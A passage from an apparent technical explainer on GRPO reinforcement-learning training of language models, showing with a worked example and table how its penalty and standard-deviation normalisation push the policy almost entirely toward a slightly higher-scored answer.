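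The formulas differ partly because GRPO's penalty differs slightly from the usual one. Near the final policy, it acts like the *reverse* KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a policy for nearly abandoning an answer that the reference policy gives. Suppose the reference policy chooses plan A 10% of the time and plan B 90%, the judge's noisy scores put A ahead in 60% of comparisons, and β is 0.04, a common default when the paper appeared. With groups of two, GRPO raises the probability of choosing A to 82%. With the usual penalty, it would reach 94%.

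Dividing by the standard deviation makes a larger difference. If the scores are free of noise and A's is higher, the same starting point leads to these final probabilities for A:

| A's lead in score | Standard training | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.80 | over 99.9% | 96% | 99.9% |

In standard training, a lead of 0.02 shifts the policy slightly towards A. With GRPO, the policy learns to choose A almost every time, whether A is slightly better or far better. Replacing GRPO's penalty with the usual one wouldn't change this, because the advantages still wouldn't depend on the size of the lead. According to Vojnovic and Yun, getting the result of standard training requires both changing the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
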